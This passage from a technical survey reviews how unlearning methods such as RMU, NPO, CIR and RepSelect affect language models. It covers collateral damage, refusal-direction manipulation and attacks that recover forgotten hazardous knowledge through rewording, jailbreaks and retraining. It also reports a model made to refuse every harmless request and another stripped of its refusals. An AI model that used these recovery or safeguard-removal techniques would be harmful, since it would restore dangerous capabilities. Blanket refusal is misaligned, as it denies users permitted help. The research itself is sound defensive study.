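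SHRED runs the original model on each forget text, leaves out the opening tokens or the question, and selects the less probable half of the remaining tokens to forget. At each of those positions, it removes the memorised token from the model's predictions and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to one. For example, if the memorised token is "June" and the model predicts "June" with a probability of 0.6, "May" with 0.3 and "April" with 0.1, the target becomes 0.75 for "May" and 0.25 for "April". At all other positions, the target is the model's original predictions. SHRED then trains the model to match these targets, so the ordinary words in the forget set serve as a retain set.

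On TOFU with 20 authors to forget, Hu and colleagues report a model utility of 0.66, higher than the 0.61 of a retrained model. This utility is an average, and the model still lost neighbouring knowledge. The probability of correct answers about the remaining fictitious authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74. Correct answers about real authors and world facts became more likely, apparently because learning the fictitious authors had displaced some of what the model knew before, and this raised the average. Ordinary words in the forget set can preserve a model's English but not its knowledge of other people, because they contain no facts about them.

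SHRED also did well on RWKU, where it lowered the forget score from 80.1 to 27.7 while general ability fell from 63.5 to 56.5. CEU, which uses a retain set, did slightly better on both measures (26.5 and 58.2) in Hu and colleagues' main results for RWKU, although they say that SHRED offers the best available trade-off on all their test beds. RMU with a retain set did worse than SHRED on both, scoring 35.0 and 46.5.

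In a relearning test on TOFU, Hu and colleagues trained the unlearned models on 40 of the forgotten questions. The probability of correct answers rose by 0.15 after SHRED, by 0.47 after NPO and by 0.67 after RMU. In a retrained model, which had nothing to recover, it rose by 0.05.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that SHRED is not suited to WMDP. SHRED can lower the probability of a fact only if the forget text contains that fact, and the WMDP papers do not cover everything in the questions.

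### Facts or only a name

On Mistral, RMU removed as much biosecurity knowledge with generated textbooks as with real papers. But in the matched comparison by Tan and colleagues, it removed very little when it used the prompts written for Geometric Unlearning. This may be because textbooks contain the facts to be forgotten, whereas these prompts contain only a name and invented details. None of these studies tested this explanation by varying only the amount of factual content.

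Several results fit the explanation. Forgetting in WMDP depends on the technical terms in the text, and the prompts contain no comparable terms for the facts about an author. If forgetting some facts about a person does not make a model forget the rest, prompts that contain none of those facts should be even less effective.

But the facts cannot be necessary for every method, since Geometric Unlearning and LUNAR both suppressed far more than RMU did with the same prompts. The facts also don't seem to need careful checking. MAGE doesn't verify its statements, yet it produced much more forgetting on RWKU than DirectQA, which also needs no outside text but does check for correctness. With NPO, MAGE lowered the forget score from 0.68 to 0.33, while DirectQA left it at 0.68.

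The position of the training signal may explain the conflict at least as well. RMU needs only text that produces hidden states similar to those that later questions produce. In a biosecurity textbook, it can act on thousands of relevant tokens, but with the name-only prompts it may have acted on little more than the placeholder answers. The targets also differ in difficulty, because it is easier to disrupt everything a model computes about virology than to disrupt what it computes about 20 people while sparing 180 similar ones.

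A direct test would apply RMU to every token of the same sentences about the same authors, once with the real facts and once with invented ones. If the invented version worked nearly as well, the lack of real facts would not explain why RMU failed with the name-only prompts.

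## Damage to other knowledge and behaviour

Every unlearning method changes weights or hidden states that the model also uses for other topics. This can damage the model's knowledge of facts close to the target and its answers to ordinary questions that contain a word from the forget set. It can also change general behaviour, such as how readily the model refuses a request.

### How a change spreads

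If two questions have almost the same hidden state at a layer, an edit there affects both in almost the same way. Suppose a question about the target has the hidden state (4, 3), and two harmless questions about related facts have (3, −1) and (4, 1). As in Nullify, the edit adds (w·h)r to each hidden state h, where r is the push and w·h sets its strength. With w = (1/13, 3/13), the strength is 1 for the target and 0 for the first harmless question. If the retain set contains only the first harmless question, the edit looks perfect, even though the second receives 54% of the push.

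Methods that train whole layers can make finer distinctions between what to remove and what to keep, but training does little to encourage this for material missing from the retain text. Generated retain prompts leave out a lot of material, which may be why LUNAR lost so much utility when it used prompts about invented people.

Unlearning can also damage how the model processes a single word. RMU changes the hidden state of every token in the forget text, including the name of a virus. If the retain text never mentions that virus, the model isn't trained to process the name normally in a harmless sentence.

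### From close questions to distant ones

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a set of questions for measuring how far the damage extends. One of its four topics to forget is the Challenger disaster of 1986. The retain questions, which test what the model should still know, are divided into 16 tiers. The closest tier covers other facts about the same space shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, and later tiers cover the shuttle Columbia, other accidents and other space missions. Some additional questions copy the form of the forget questions, and others use the same words in another sense, such as "Challenger" in "Challenger Deep", the deepest point in the ocean.

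Language models wrote the questions, and the tested models knew many of the answers from their original training. The methods therefore worked without the original data, but their forget sets contained the facts.

For comparison, Peleg and colleagues built an older-style test, whose retain questions are reworded versions of those used in training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the older-style data and scored it on both tests. The table shows the percentage of retain questions the model answered correctly. RMU is the only representation-level method in the table. PDU, JensUn and JensUn++ are further output-level methods, and the last two train the model to refuse.

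| Method | Older test | New questions, same distance | Same shuttle | More distant topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 27.7 | 36.0 | 44.0 | 47.6 |
| GradDiff | 44.9 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 18.8 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 38.0 |
| PDU | 46.4 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 34.0 |
| JensUn | 26.9 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 43.2 |
| JensUn++ | 24.1 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 43.2 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 44.8 |

GradDiff, NPO and PDU lost between 12 and 22 points on new questions at the same distance from the target as the retain questions. On the older test, no method seemed to do much damage, and these three seemed to improve the model because it had learned the answers to the retain questions. JensUn, JensUn++ and RMU did better on the new questions, probably because they keep the model close to its original outputs or hidden states instead of teaching it answers.

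Every method did badly on questions about the shuttle itself. The scores for that tier apparently come from only 25 questions, but a fall from 44% to zero is too large to be noise. MMLU scores barely reflected this damage, falling from 58.0% to 56.8% with GradDiff and to 57.2% with RMU.

After RMU, the model had lost the harmless facts about the shuttle but had not forgotten the disaster. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of any question about it reveals the answer. By that standard, the model had forgotten none of the 25 facts about the disaster, because reversed questions, which state the fact and ask which event it belongs to, were enough to reveal them all.

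Better training data reduced much of the damage from GradDiff. When Peleg and colleagues trained on SUITE's own questions, including some about the shuttle, the average retain score after GradDiff rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% before unlearning. NPO did not improve on this measure, and RMU still did not remove the target knowledge. Writing such questions requires knowing which facts are closely related to the target, which is easy for a famous shuttle but much harder for a private person the developer knows only by name.

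### Harmless questions that contain a target word

Peleg and colleagues also asked the models trained on the older-style data ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger". The RMU model answered all ten with gibberish, repeating phrases such as "in the year" when asked which carmaker produces the Challenger. When the name was written with a small c, it answered "Dodge", and its answers to the other lower-case questions were also readable, though often wrong. RMU's effect apparently depended on one capitalised token, whatever the question was about. Among the output-level methods, the JensUn model inserted its trained "No" into six answers, and the NPO model mentioned the disaster in two.

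One remedy is to include such questions in training. Peleg and colleagues call this essential, but their own ablation gives little support for the claim. Accuracy on these questions was 62% when JensUn++'s training included them and 68% when it did not. Peleg and colleagues suggest that the questions about the shuttle, which contain the same word, may have had the same effect.

In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), several of whom also developed Adaptive RMU, measured this effect on general knowledge. They made Zephyr-7B unlearn biology and computer security with the WMDP proxy texts, then replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2". This should make the questions slightly easier, if anything, and the original model did score a little higher.

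The table gives accuracy in percent. KL and MSE are two ways to keep the model's predictions on retain text close to the original ones. The last column shows the effect of a remedy explained below.

| Method | Level | MMLU | With the virus name | With the virus name, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | Representation | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | Representation | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
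| NPO with KL | Output | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO with MSE | Output | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| SimNPO with MSE | Output | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 |
| Refusal tuning (DPO) with MSE | Output | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

Models lost an average of 23.3% of their original accuracy under three representation-level methods and 43.3% under six output-level methods. A single irrelevant wrong answer caused one refusal-tuned model's accuracy to fall to chance.

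Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who are not the SHRED team, found the opposite ranking with BLUR, their benchmark for cases in which forget and retain content overlap. In one test, also on Zephyr-7B and WMDP, they replaced a wrong MMLU option with a random term from the forget set, such as "Mpro". The RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the accuracy of models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than two points and mostly rose.

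Hu and colleagues suggest that output-level training makes the forget terms so improbable that the model easily rules them out as answers. This doesn't explain why NPO collapsed in the other experiment. The choice of term may matter, because Dang and colleagues found that phrases closer in meaning to the documents they came from did more harm. The two experiments also used different training settings. RMU lost about ten points in both, so that result is fairly solid, but it is still unclear which kind of method is more fragile.

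### Forget words as triggers

Dang and colleagues compare this failure to a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in the input. Unlearning can plant such a rule by accident, with the forget words as the trigger and the disturbed hidden state as the response. This account, like the gate that Ren and colleagues inferred, implies that unlearning only suppresses the target knowledge.

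In their mathematical analysis, they assume that a forget word in an ordinary question adds a small random error ε, with variance η in each coordinate, to the question's hidden state. The output then changes by about Jε, where J is again the output's sensitivity to changes in the hidden state. Words that cause larger errors should therefore do more damage, and so should a stronger push during unlearning. When they varied the push in RMU and Adaptive RMU, a stronger push did cause more damage.

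The measured changes at layer 7 looked roughly like random noise centred on zero, at least along the two plotted directions. This does not fit well with the backdoor account, in which a forget word should push the hidden state toward a particular target.

Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, adds a little random noise to the frozen model's hidden states on retain text. RMU's retain target changes from h₀ to h₀ + δ, where δ is noise with variance ν. For output-level methods, the target is the frozen model's predictions from the noisy state. This training should make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those from forget words.

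The remedy recovered on average 66.3% of the lost accuracy for representation-level methods and 51.7% for output-level ones. Ordinary MMLU and WMDP scores hardly changed. The remedy worked less well on longer inserted phrases. With four-word phrases, RMU's accuracy was 48.3% without the remedy and 47.5% with it. The treated models also relearned forgotten material faster.

Dang and colleagues call the remedy theoretically guaranteed, but their theorem promises much less than that suggests. It estimates the probability that the noise fully cancels the harm from a forget word:

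P ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(√(η/ν) / (1 + G))

G is the model's sensitivity with the forget word in the question, divided by its sensitivity without it. If η = ν and G = 1, P is about 35%. More noise raises P, but never above 50%. In practice, too much noise made accuracy fall again.

### Questions that mix forget and retain content

Some questions don't clearly fall under either the knowledge to be removed or the knowledge to be kept. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is medical, but Botox's active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a biological weapon.

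Most of BLUR uses a simpler mixture, a forget question followed by an unrelated retain question. One prompt combines a question about a norovirus experiment with one about Euler's theorem in number theory. After gradient ascent with a KL loss, Zephyr-7B's answer to the theorem question alone was mostly readable, but had junk symbols scattered through it. Its answer to the combined prompt contained no usable information about the theorem.

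Hu and colleagues used ROUGE, on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how much of the original model's answer to the retain question survived. They tested only output-level methods. For NPO, the score on Harry Potter prompts fell from 0.30 when the retain question stood alone to 0.15 in the combined prompt. On RWKU it fell from 0.19 to 0.05, and on TOFU from 0.52 to 0.30.

These drops probably exaggerate the damage, because the reference answer is what the original model wrote when it saw only the retain question. In the Euler example, the original model worded its answer quite differently when it had to answer both questions, which would lower its score too. Hu and colleagues give no score for the original model on the combined prompts.

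Another test avoids this problem by having a language model grade the answers from 1 to 5. Its 50 questions ask for comparisons between Harry Potter and *The Lord of the Rings*, for instance between the Elder Wand and the One Ring. After the models had unlearned Harry Potter, more than 80% of their answers scored below 3 for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. But as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how a model that knows only one of the two series should answer some of these questions.

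### New behaviour from a meaningful direction

In these examples, the damage appears when a question resembles the forget set or contains its words. *Beyond Forgetting*, the study that pushed hidden states toward a concept instead of a random point, shows that unlearning can also change behaviour on tasks unrelated to the target.

To find a concept's direction v, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish two sets of prompts, for example harmful and harmless instructions. They made the model unlearn the WMDP topics in two ways. The first moves the hidden states of forget text toward the concept, using h₀ + c·v as the target. The second weakens the concept by subtracting c times the projection onto v. The retain set was Wikitext, as with RMU. The table shows the results in percent, and its last two columns compare a random direction with a meaningful one.

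| Behaviour and model | Before | Random | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the truthful answer (Zephyr-7B) | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| Labels negative sentences as negative, with a push toward "positive" (Zephyr-7B) | 82.5 | 77.1 | 43.9 |
| Refuses harmless instructions (Llama-3-8B) | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuses harmful instructions, with the direction removed (Llama-3-8B) | 98.1 | 98.1 | 1.9 |
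| Names the capital when given only a country (Zephyr-7B) | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
| Solves school mathematics problems without examples (Qwen2.5-7B) | 10.1 | 6.8 | 47.2 |

The most worrying result is the model that refused every harmless instruction in the test, up from 3.8% before unlearning. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can misclassify individual answers but could hardly account for so large an increase. The model's MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, so a developer relying on MMLU would have missed the problem. Using Wikitext as retain data probably does little to preserve a model's response to instructions. LUNAR and Geometric Unlearning also push models toward refusal, but their retain data consist of questions and prompts, which should protect ordinary requests better.

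Removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, from 58.7% to 38.4%, but it also made the model comply with almost every harmful request. The researchers warn that someone could use the method to strip a model of its safeguards.

The models already had most of the abilities that improved. Zephyr named 91.5% of the capitals when the prompt stated the task, and Qwen solved 81.8% of the mathematics problems after seeing five worked examples. The new direction seems to partly replace these instructions and examples. Qwen's improvement in mathematics also came with a large drop in its MMLU score, from 71.8% to 58.7%, while its WMDP score was still 41.6%.

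Pushing hidden representations in a random direction can also do damage. In one run, Mistral-7B failed to give a valid label to 93.2% of positive sentences after such a push. In another run, with negative sentences, it almost always gave a valid label, so the outcome may depend heavily on the settings.

Adding the same concept vectors at run time, without training, also changed the models' behaviour, but it did not remove the WMDP knowledge selectively. The control vector that damaged general knowledge on RWKU had a similar problem.

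### Refusals, false answers and gibberish

In the examples so far, RMU tends to produce gibberish in replies to users, while LUNAR and Geometric Unlearning produce refusals. Output-level methods can produce gibberish, refusals, or fluent but wrong answers.

Peleg and colleagues made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget all four SUITE topics in sequence, this time with SUITE's own training data, and then measured how often it produced gibberish. They left out RMU, which had failed to make the model forget the first topic. All the methods below are output-level, and the figures are percentages.

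| Method | Facts still revealed | Gibberish on forget questions | Closest retain questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95 | 0.4 | 44.0 |
| GradDiff | 38 | 84.1 | 17.3 |
| PDU | 33 | 79.6 | 30.7 |
| JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 25.3 |
| NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 38.7 |

A language model judged which answers were gibberish, and in a separate check it disagreed with human judges on only 4 of 278 answers.

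Unlike gibberish, a fluent false answer can mislead the user. Only JensUn++ produced less gibberish than NPO, but NPO's readable answers could be harmful. When asked about a 2007 incident in Britney Spears's life, the NPO model answered with a made-up sexual scandal. A made-up scandal may be worse than the original fact for someone who has asked a company to delete their personal information.

A refusal avoids both problems, and JensUn++ shows that an output-level method can produce refusals reliably. It trains the model to refuse immediately in half of the cases and after part of the original answer in the rest. Without the second kind of training, the model still produced 48% of the facts about the Challenger disaster, compared with none when training included it. Geometric Unlearning had the same weakness on the smaller model.

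A standard refusal such as "I don't know" may reveal that the developer removed something, as Hu and colleagues point out. Refusals can also spread to harmless questions. After training on the older-style data, the JensUn++ model replied that it was "unable to verify this information" when asked when the shuttle first flew. The original model had correctly answered 1983. The new reply withholds a harmless fact but does not mislead the user, who can look up the date elsewhere.

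## Attempts to recover the forgotten knowledge

A model that refuses a question or answers it with nonsense may still have the answer in its weights. Researchers check for this by asking in a different way, or by training the model a little more and asking again. Anyone who can chat with a model can reword a question, but further training requires the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, so it matters most for models whose weights are public.

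### Asking differently

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about all 200 TOFU authors and then applied six unlearning methods, using the original questions and answers. Two of the methods, which add material to the prompt without changing the weights, failed on larger requests, with a forget quality of 0.006 or lower when there were 20 authors to forget. The researchers therefore ran recovery attacks on only the other four: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which trains the model to prefer plausible alternatives to the original answer.

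The attack used 40 questions about two authors. A second language model reworded each question in eight general ways, such as role-play and multiple choice, and revised the versions that failed. A third model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality | Leaks, average of eight kinds | Leaks, multiple choice | Leaks, text completion |
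|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – | – |

By this measure, unlearning prevented very few leaks, even where forget quality was almost perfect. The version closest to a plain question leaked in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases, so clever wording cannot fully explain the leaks. Forget quality is also a lenient test with only two authors.

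Some of the leaks are unmistakable. The AltPO model reproduced, word for word, the original answer naming the French literary prize that one author had supposedly won. The NPO model reproduced a long sentence about the other author's parents, also word for word. Gupta and colleagues' main example is weaker. Their SimNPO model gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone could guess from his name.

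However, the leak rates are probably too high. The judge's scores correlate closely with word overlap with the correct answer (0.924), and models that never learned the TOFU answers reach an overlap of about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.2, such a model might often count as leaking too. Without its leak rate, we cannot tell how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% reflects surviving knowledge.

RMU's figure is the highest and the most doubtful. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. Three of the ten came from the RMU model. Two of these falsely described an author as a writer on computer programming, and the judge counted one of them as a leak. The third revealed part of the answer and scored 0.214, barely above the threshold.

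Translated questions produced far fewer leaks. When the researchers asked the same questions in seven other languages, 2.95% of replies had a word overlap above 0.3 with the reference answer. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Word overlap would miss a correct reply in Japanese if the reference answer was in English, so the zeros are weak evidence that nothing leaked.

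Other work gives more reason to worry about translation. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that questions in other languages could still retrieve the targeted information from models that had met a fixed criterion for forgetting. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) unlearned an English sentence about the capital of France in a small Llama model and measured the effect on its translations. The effect was 54% as strong in German as in English, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese.

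An average over several kinds of question understates the risk from a determined user, who needs only one kind to work. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore scores each model by the most successful of several jailbreak methods. A user can also ask the same question many times. If a model reveals a fact in 2% of its replies, and the replies are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 replies will reveal it. When the other replies are refusals, the user can easily spot the answer.

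### Training on other facts

Further training can teach a model the facts that unlearning was meant to remove. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), object that some tests add so much new information, through training or the prompt, that a good score afterwards is weak evidence that the knowledge was still in the model beforehand. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to avoid this problem by retraining on data that does not directly give the answers to the test questions, though such data can still contain hints.

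Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use facts that reveal nothing about one another, so retraining a model on some of them cannot teach it the others. For example, knowing when one event happened does not tell anyone whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They make a model unlearn a set of such facts, retrain it on four fifths of them (628 questions) and test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). If accuracy on the test questions rises well above guessing, the answers must still have been in the weights, and the retraining has only undone whatever kept the model from giving them.

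They checked this reasoning with random birth years for invented people. A model that had no earlier training on these people was retrained on some of them, and then scored at most 31.2% on test questions about the rest, where guessing would give 25%.

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three methods: GradDiff, RMU, and training on false versions of the facts. GPT-4o turned the test questions and answers into plain sentences for unlearning, so the methods used the facts themselves but not the original training data. These included the dates of 20th-century events and facts from a version of WMDP from which the researchers had removed overlapping questions.

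For all three methods, retraining brought accuracy on facts from the model's original training back to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same retraining. This held at settings where the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on retained knowledge.

The 88% recovery rate is the retrained model's accuracy divided by the original model's accuracy, not the share of lost accuracy that was regained. For example, if the original model scores 64%, the unlearned model 30%, and the retrained model 56.3%, the recovery rate is 56.3/64 = 88%, but the model has regained only 77% of the 34 points it lost. The rate also cannot be expected to reach zero, because a model with no knowledge left would score about 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 39%.

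Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge had fallen to 25%, but retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates. They also retrained the RMU model that Li and colleagues had published and recovered most of the knowledge it had lost.

The results were different for the random birth years, which the researchers had first taught the model themselves. The recovery rate was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on false facts, but still high for RMU. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that a method can look more durable on TOFU or UnlearnPII than it would on knowledge from the original training.

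A low recovery rate does not prove that facts were removed, because if a model suppressed each fact by a separate mechanism, retraining on some might not release the others. To make separate suppression more likely, the researchers taught a model birth years using only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them using only the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birth years, so the model had to treat each person separately. Accuracy on the suppressed facts rose from 35% after unlearning to 83% after retraining. The retraining test therefore detected the suppressed facts in this case, although a real unlearning method might hide facts in ways it would miss.

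### Which methods resist further training

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 methods on WMDP biology, again with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It groups the methods into three families. The first lowers the probability of the original answers and includes GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO. The second, representation misalignment, includes RMU and Representation Rerouting. The third trains the model to refuse or to respond like a novice.

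The researchers trained each unlearned model either on samples from the forget set or on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics. Training on the forget samples restored more of the forgotten knowledge. Among methods without special protection, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted this training better than the representation-level and refusal methods. After training on unrelated tasks, the order could reverse, and RMU resisted relearning better than NPO on multiple-choice questions.

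Training on unrelated data matters because a firm that adapts a model to its own work can undo unlearning by accident. RMU seems to protect comparatively well against this but comparatively poorly against deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge.

Training on forget samples can re-teach facts, so this experiment is better for ranking methods than for measuring how much knowledge remained. The ranking also varies between studies. The SHRED tests on TOFU also showed more recovery after RMU than after NPO, but Tan and colleagues found the opposite when they measured word overlap.

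NPO may resist recovery partly because it damages the model. Fan and colleagues found that NPO harmed the model's ability to write free-form answers much more than RMU did, although the two methods looked similar on multiple-choice tests of general ability. They suggest that this damage also explains why methods in NPO's family resist jailbreaks better, since a model that writes badly has trouble revealing anything. Methods with built-in protection against retraining mostly did better, but one of them, TAR, led to much worse free-form answers than RMU.

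### Changing only what is specific to a fact

Sondej and Yang think unlearning is easy to reverse because it mostly damages what the target shares with other knowledge. For example, a model could become less likely to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France by forgetting the fact, or by getting worse at anything involving capitals. When they compared weight updates, the update for unlearning France's capital also affected Spain's capital, 84% as strongly. An attacker who retrains the model on other capitals repairs the shared part, which also restores the answer "Paris".

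Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), filters the shared part out of each update. A weight matrix in an MLP block receives a vector a for each token, its input activation. Backpropagation, the procedure that traces an error back through the network, provides a second vector g, which indicates how the matrix's output should change. The usual update is the product of the two, with one entry for every pair of coordinates. CIR works as follows:

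1. Run the model on the forget text and collect the vectors a and g for every MLP matrix it will train.
2. Find the directions that are common across the forget text. These are the average vector and the leading directions from PCA, 24 for a and 36 for g.
3. Subtract the projections onto these directions from a and g.
4. Build the update from what remains, and repeat until the error on ordinary Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%.

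Suppose the input activation is (5, 1, 0) for the question about France and (5, 0, 1) for the one about Spain. An update built from the first vector changes the answer about France in proportion to 5 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 26, and the answer about Spain in proportion to 5 × 5 = 25. If CIR removes the shared first coordinate, the update uses (0, 1, 0), and its effect is 1 on France and 0 on Spain. With a step 26 times as long, the model forgets Paris just as thoroughly and its answer about Madrid doesn't change, so training on Madrid has no damage to repair.

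CIR filters the signal from a loss on the model's representations, which pushes the outputs of MLP blocks until they are perpendicular to the original outputs. Sondej and Yang also keep the hidden states on retain text close to the original ones.

The researchers tested CIR on WMDP facts with a split like the one Deeb and Roger used. After retraining, accuracy was still lower than before unlearning. This lasting drop was 80 times as large as the best competitor's for biology and 30 times as large for computer security. The ratios depend as much on the competitors as on CIR, because dividing by a lasting drop close to zero gives a very large number. Under the same limit on damage, the competitors lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the researchers allowed them 30 times as much damage.

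Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested CIR independently in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They also combined it with their own addition, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the common directions from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss. In the table, "MLP breaking" is the loss that Sondej and Yang designed for CIR. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last column is for the models that unlearned computer security.

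| Method | Computer security: unlearned → retrained | Biology: unlearned → retrained | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 52.8 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 64.1 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 64.7 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 65.0 |
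| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.7 |

Retraining undid most of plain RMU's forgetting. CIR almost eliminated the damage to general knowledge, but with RMU it lowered accuracy after retraining by only two to four points. With its own loss, CIR lowered that accuracy by 19 points for computer security and 29 for biology, so the choice of loss evidently matters as much as the filter. On a third set of facts, the dates of historical events, accuracy after retraining was 37.4% for RMU with CIR and 64.3% for plain RMU, but MMLU accuracy with CIR was eight points lower than in the original model.

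Xiao and colleagues derive a formula for why common directions are easy to repair. If σ² is the variance of the hidden states along a direction, the share of the unlearning change along it that T steps of retraining reverse is roughly

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. If cT = 0.05, retraining reverses 99% of the change along a direction with variance 100, but only 5% along one with variance 1. The derivation assumes that the model responds linearly to small changes in its weights. Taken alone, it also implies that an attacker who trains 100 times as long can reverse the change along the rare direction. The researchers reply that along rare directions the training signals from different facts tend to cancel out.

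A control experiment that removed the same number of random directions, instead of the most common ones, supports the general idea. The score after retraining on computer security was 37.6%, compared with 31.6% for MCU.

### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, turn CIR into a simpler method that makes a single update. RepSelect starts from the word probabilities of the forget text, so it is an output-level method, although it shares CIR's reasoning about representations. For each MLP matrix, it works as follows:

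1. Train a small temporary add-on that makes the model more likely to produce the unwanted text. This brings out knowledge or behaviour that the model would otherwise not show.
2. Add up the gradient-ascent updates for the whole forget set, without applying them.
3. Find the 512 strongest directions in this sum, on both the input and the output side, and weaken each according to its strength.
4. Apply the filtered update once and discard the add-on.

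RepSelect multiplies the component along each of the 512 directions by λ_min/λ, where λ is the strength of that direction and λ_min is the strength of the weakest. For example, a component of 20 along a direction ten times as strong as the weakest shrinks to 2, while a component along the weakest direction stays the same. CIR instead removes its chosen directions completely.

Sondej and colleagues also measured how weight changes are distributed across directions. Of the changes within the directions they analysed, the 50 most common directions contained 34% for a simulated attacker, 33% to 41% for existing unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect. Existing methods thus make many of their changes in the same directions as an attacker's retraining.

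Experiments with RepSelect covered three models and five targets: biology, computer security, facts about ten famous people, and two unwanted tendencies, sycophancy and harmful replies about animals. In all 15 combinations of model and target, the drop in the probability of the unwanted text after retraining was still 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five other methods, which included RMU and NPO. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

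Every method had to stop once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by a small fixed amount. Within that limit, RMU and NPO made one of the models forget hardly any biology. The comparison therefore shows that RepSelect can make a model forget durably with very little damage, but not how it would compare with RMU if more damage were acceptable. The absolute gains also vary a lot. For harmful replies about animals, the lasting reduction in probability per token was about 13%.

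In another test, the researchers put a few other examples of the unwanted knowledge into the prompt. Accuracy on the biology questions was then 0.1% for RepSelect, 29.4% for RMU and 51.7% without unlearning. RepSelect's score is far below what guessing would give, which suggests that the model was avoiding the correct options or no longer giving valid answers. The researchers had tuned every method to minimise this score, which may be the reason.

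### Methods that start without the original data

CIR and RepSelect do not need the original training text. For WMDP, the forget set consisted of three short sentences that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question and answer. For one of the tendencies, ten examples were enough for RepSelect to achieve more than half of its full effect. The tested version of RepSelect did not train on a retain set. CIR can also run without one, but accuracy after retraining was then 51% for biology and 41% for computer security.

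CIR and RepSelect both need text that states the facts to be forgotten. Their filters keep whatever is rare in the forget text, and in the prompts for Geometric Unlearning the rare parts are invented organisations and associates. With those prompts, CIR would presumably direct its changes at fictional details. Methods that first get the model to state what it knows, such as MAGE or BiForget, seem better suited for use with CIR or RepSelect, if the generated statements are accurate enough.

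This account of relearning suggests that Geometric Unlearning and LUNAR are also vulnerable, because they use a single average or a single vector for all their targets. An attacker should be able to undo such a shared change by training on a few of the targets. If so, someone who knows facts about a few of the forgotten people could recover facts about all the others. This is an inference from other methods, and nobody has yet tested it on these two.

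The relearning test by Tan and colleagues leaves the question open because it used facts the model had recently learned and measured only word overlap. Other results suggest that unlearning is not necessarily fragile when a model is trained to give a different answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that training a JensUn model on some of the forgotten facts recovered little beyond those facts. However, JensUn is an output-level method that trains on questions about the facts.

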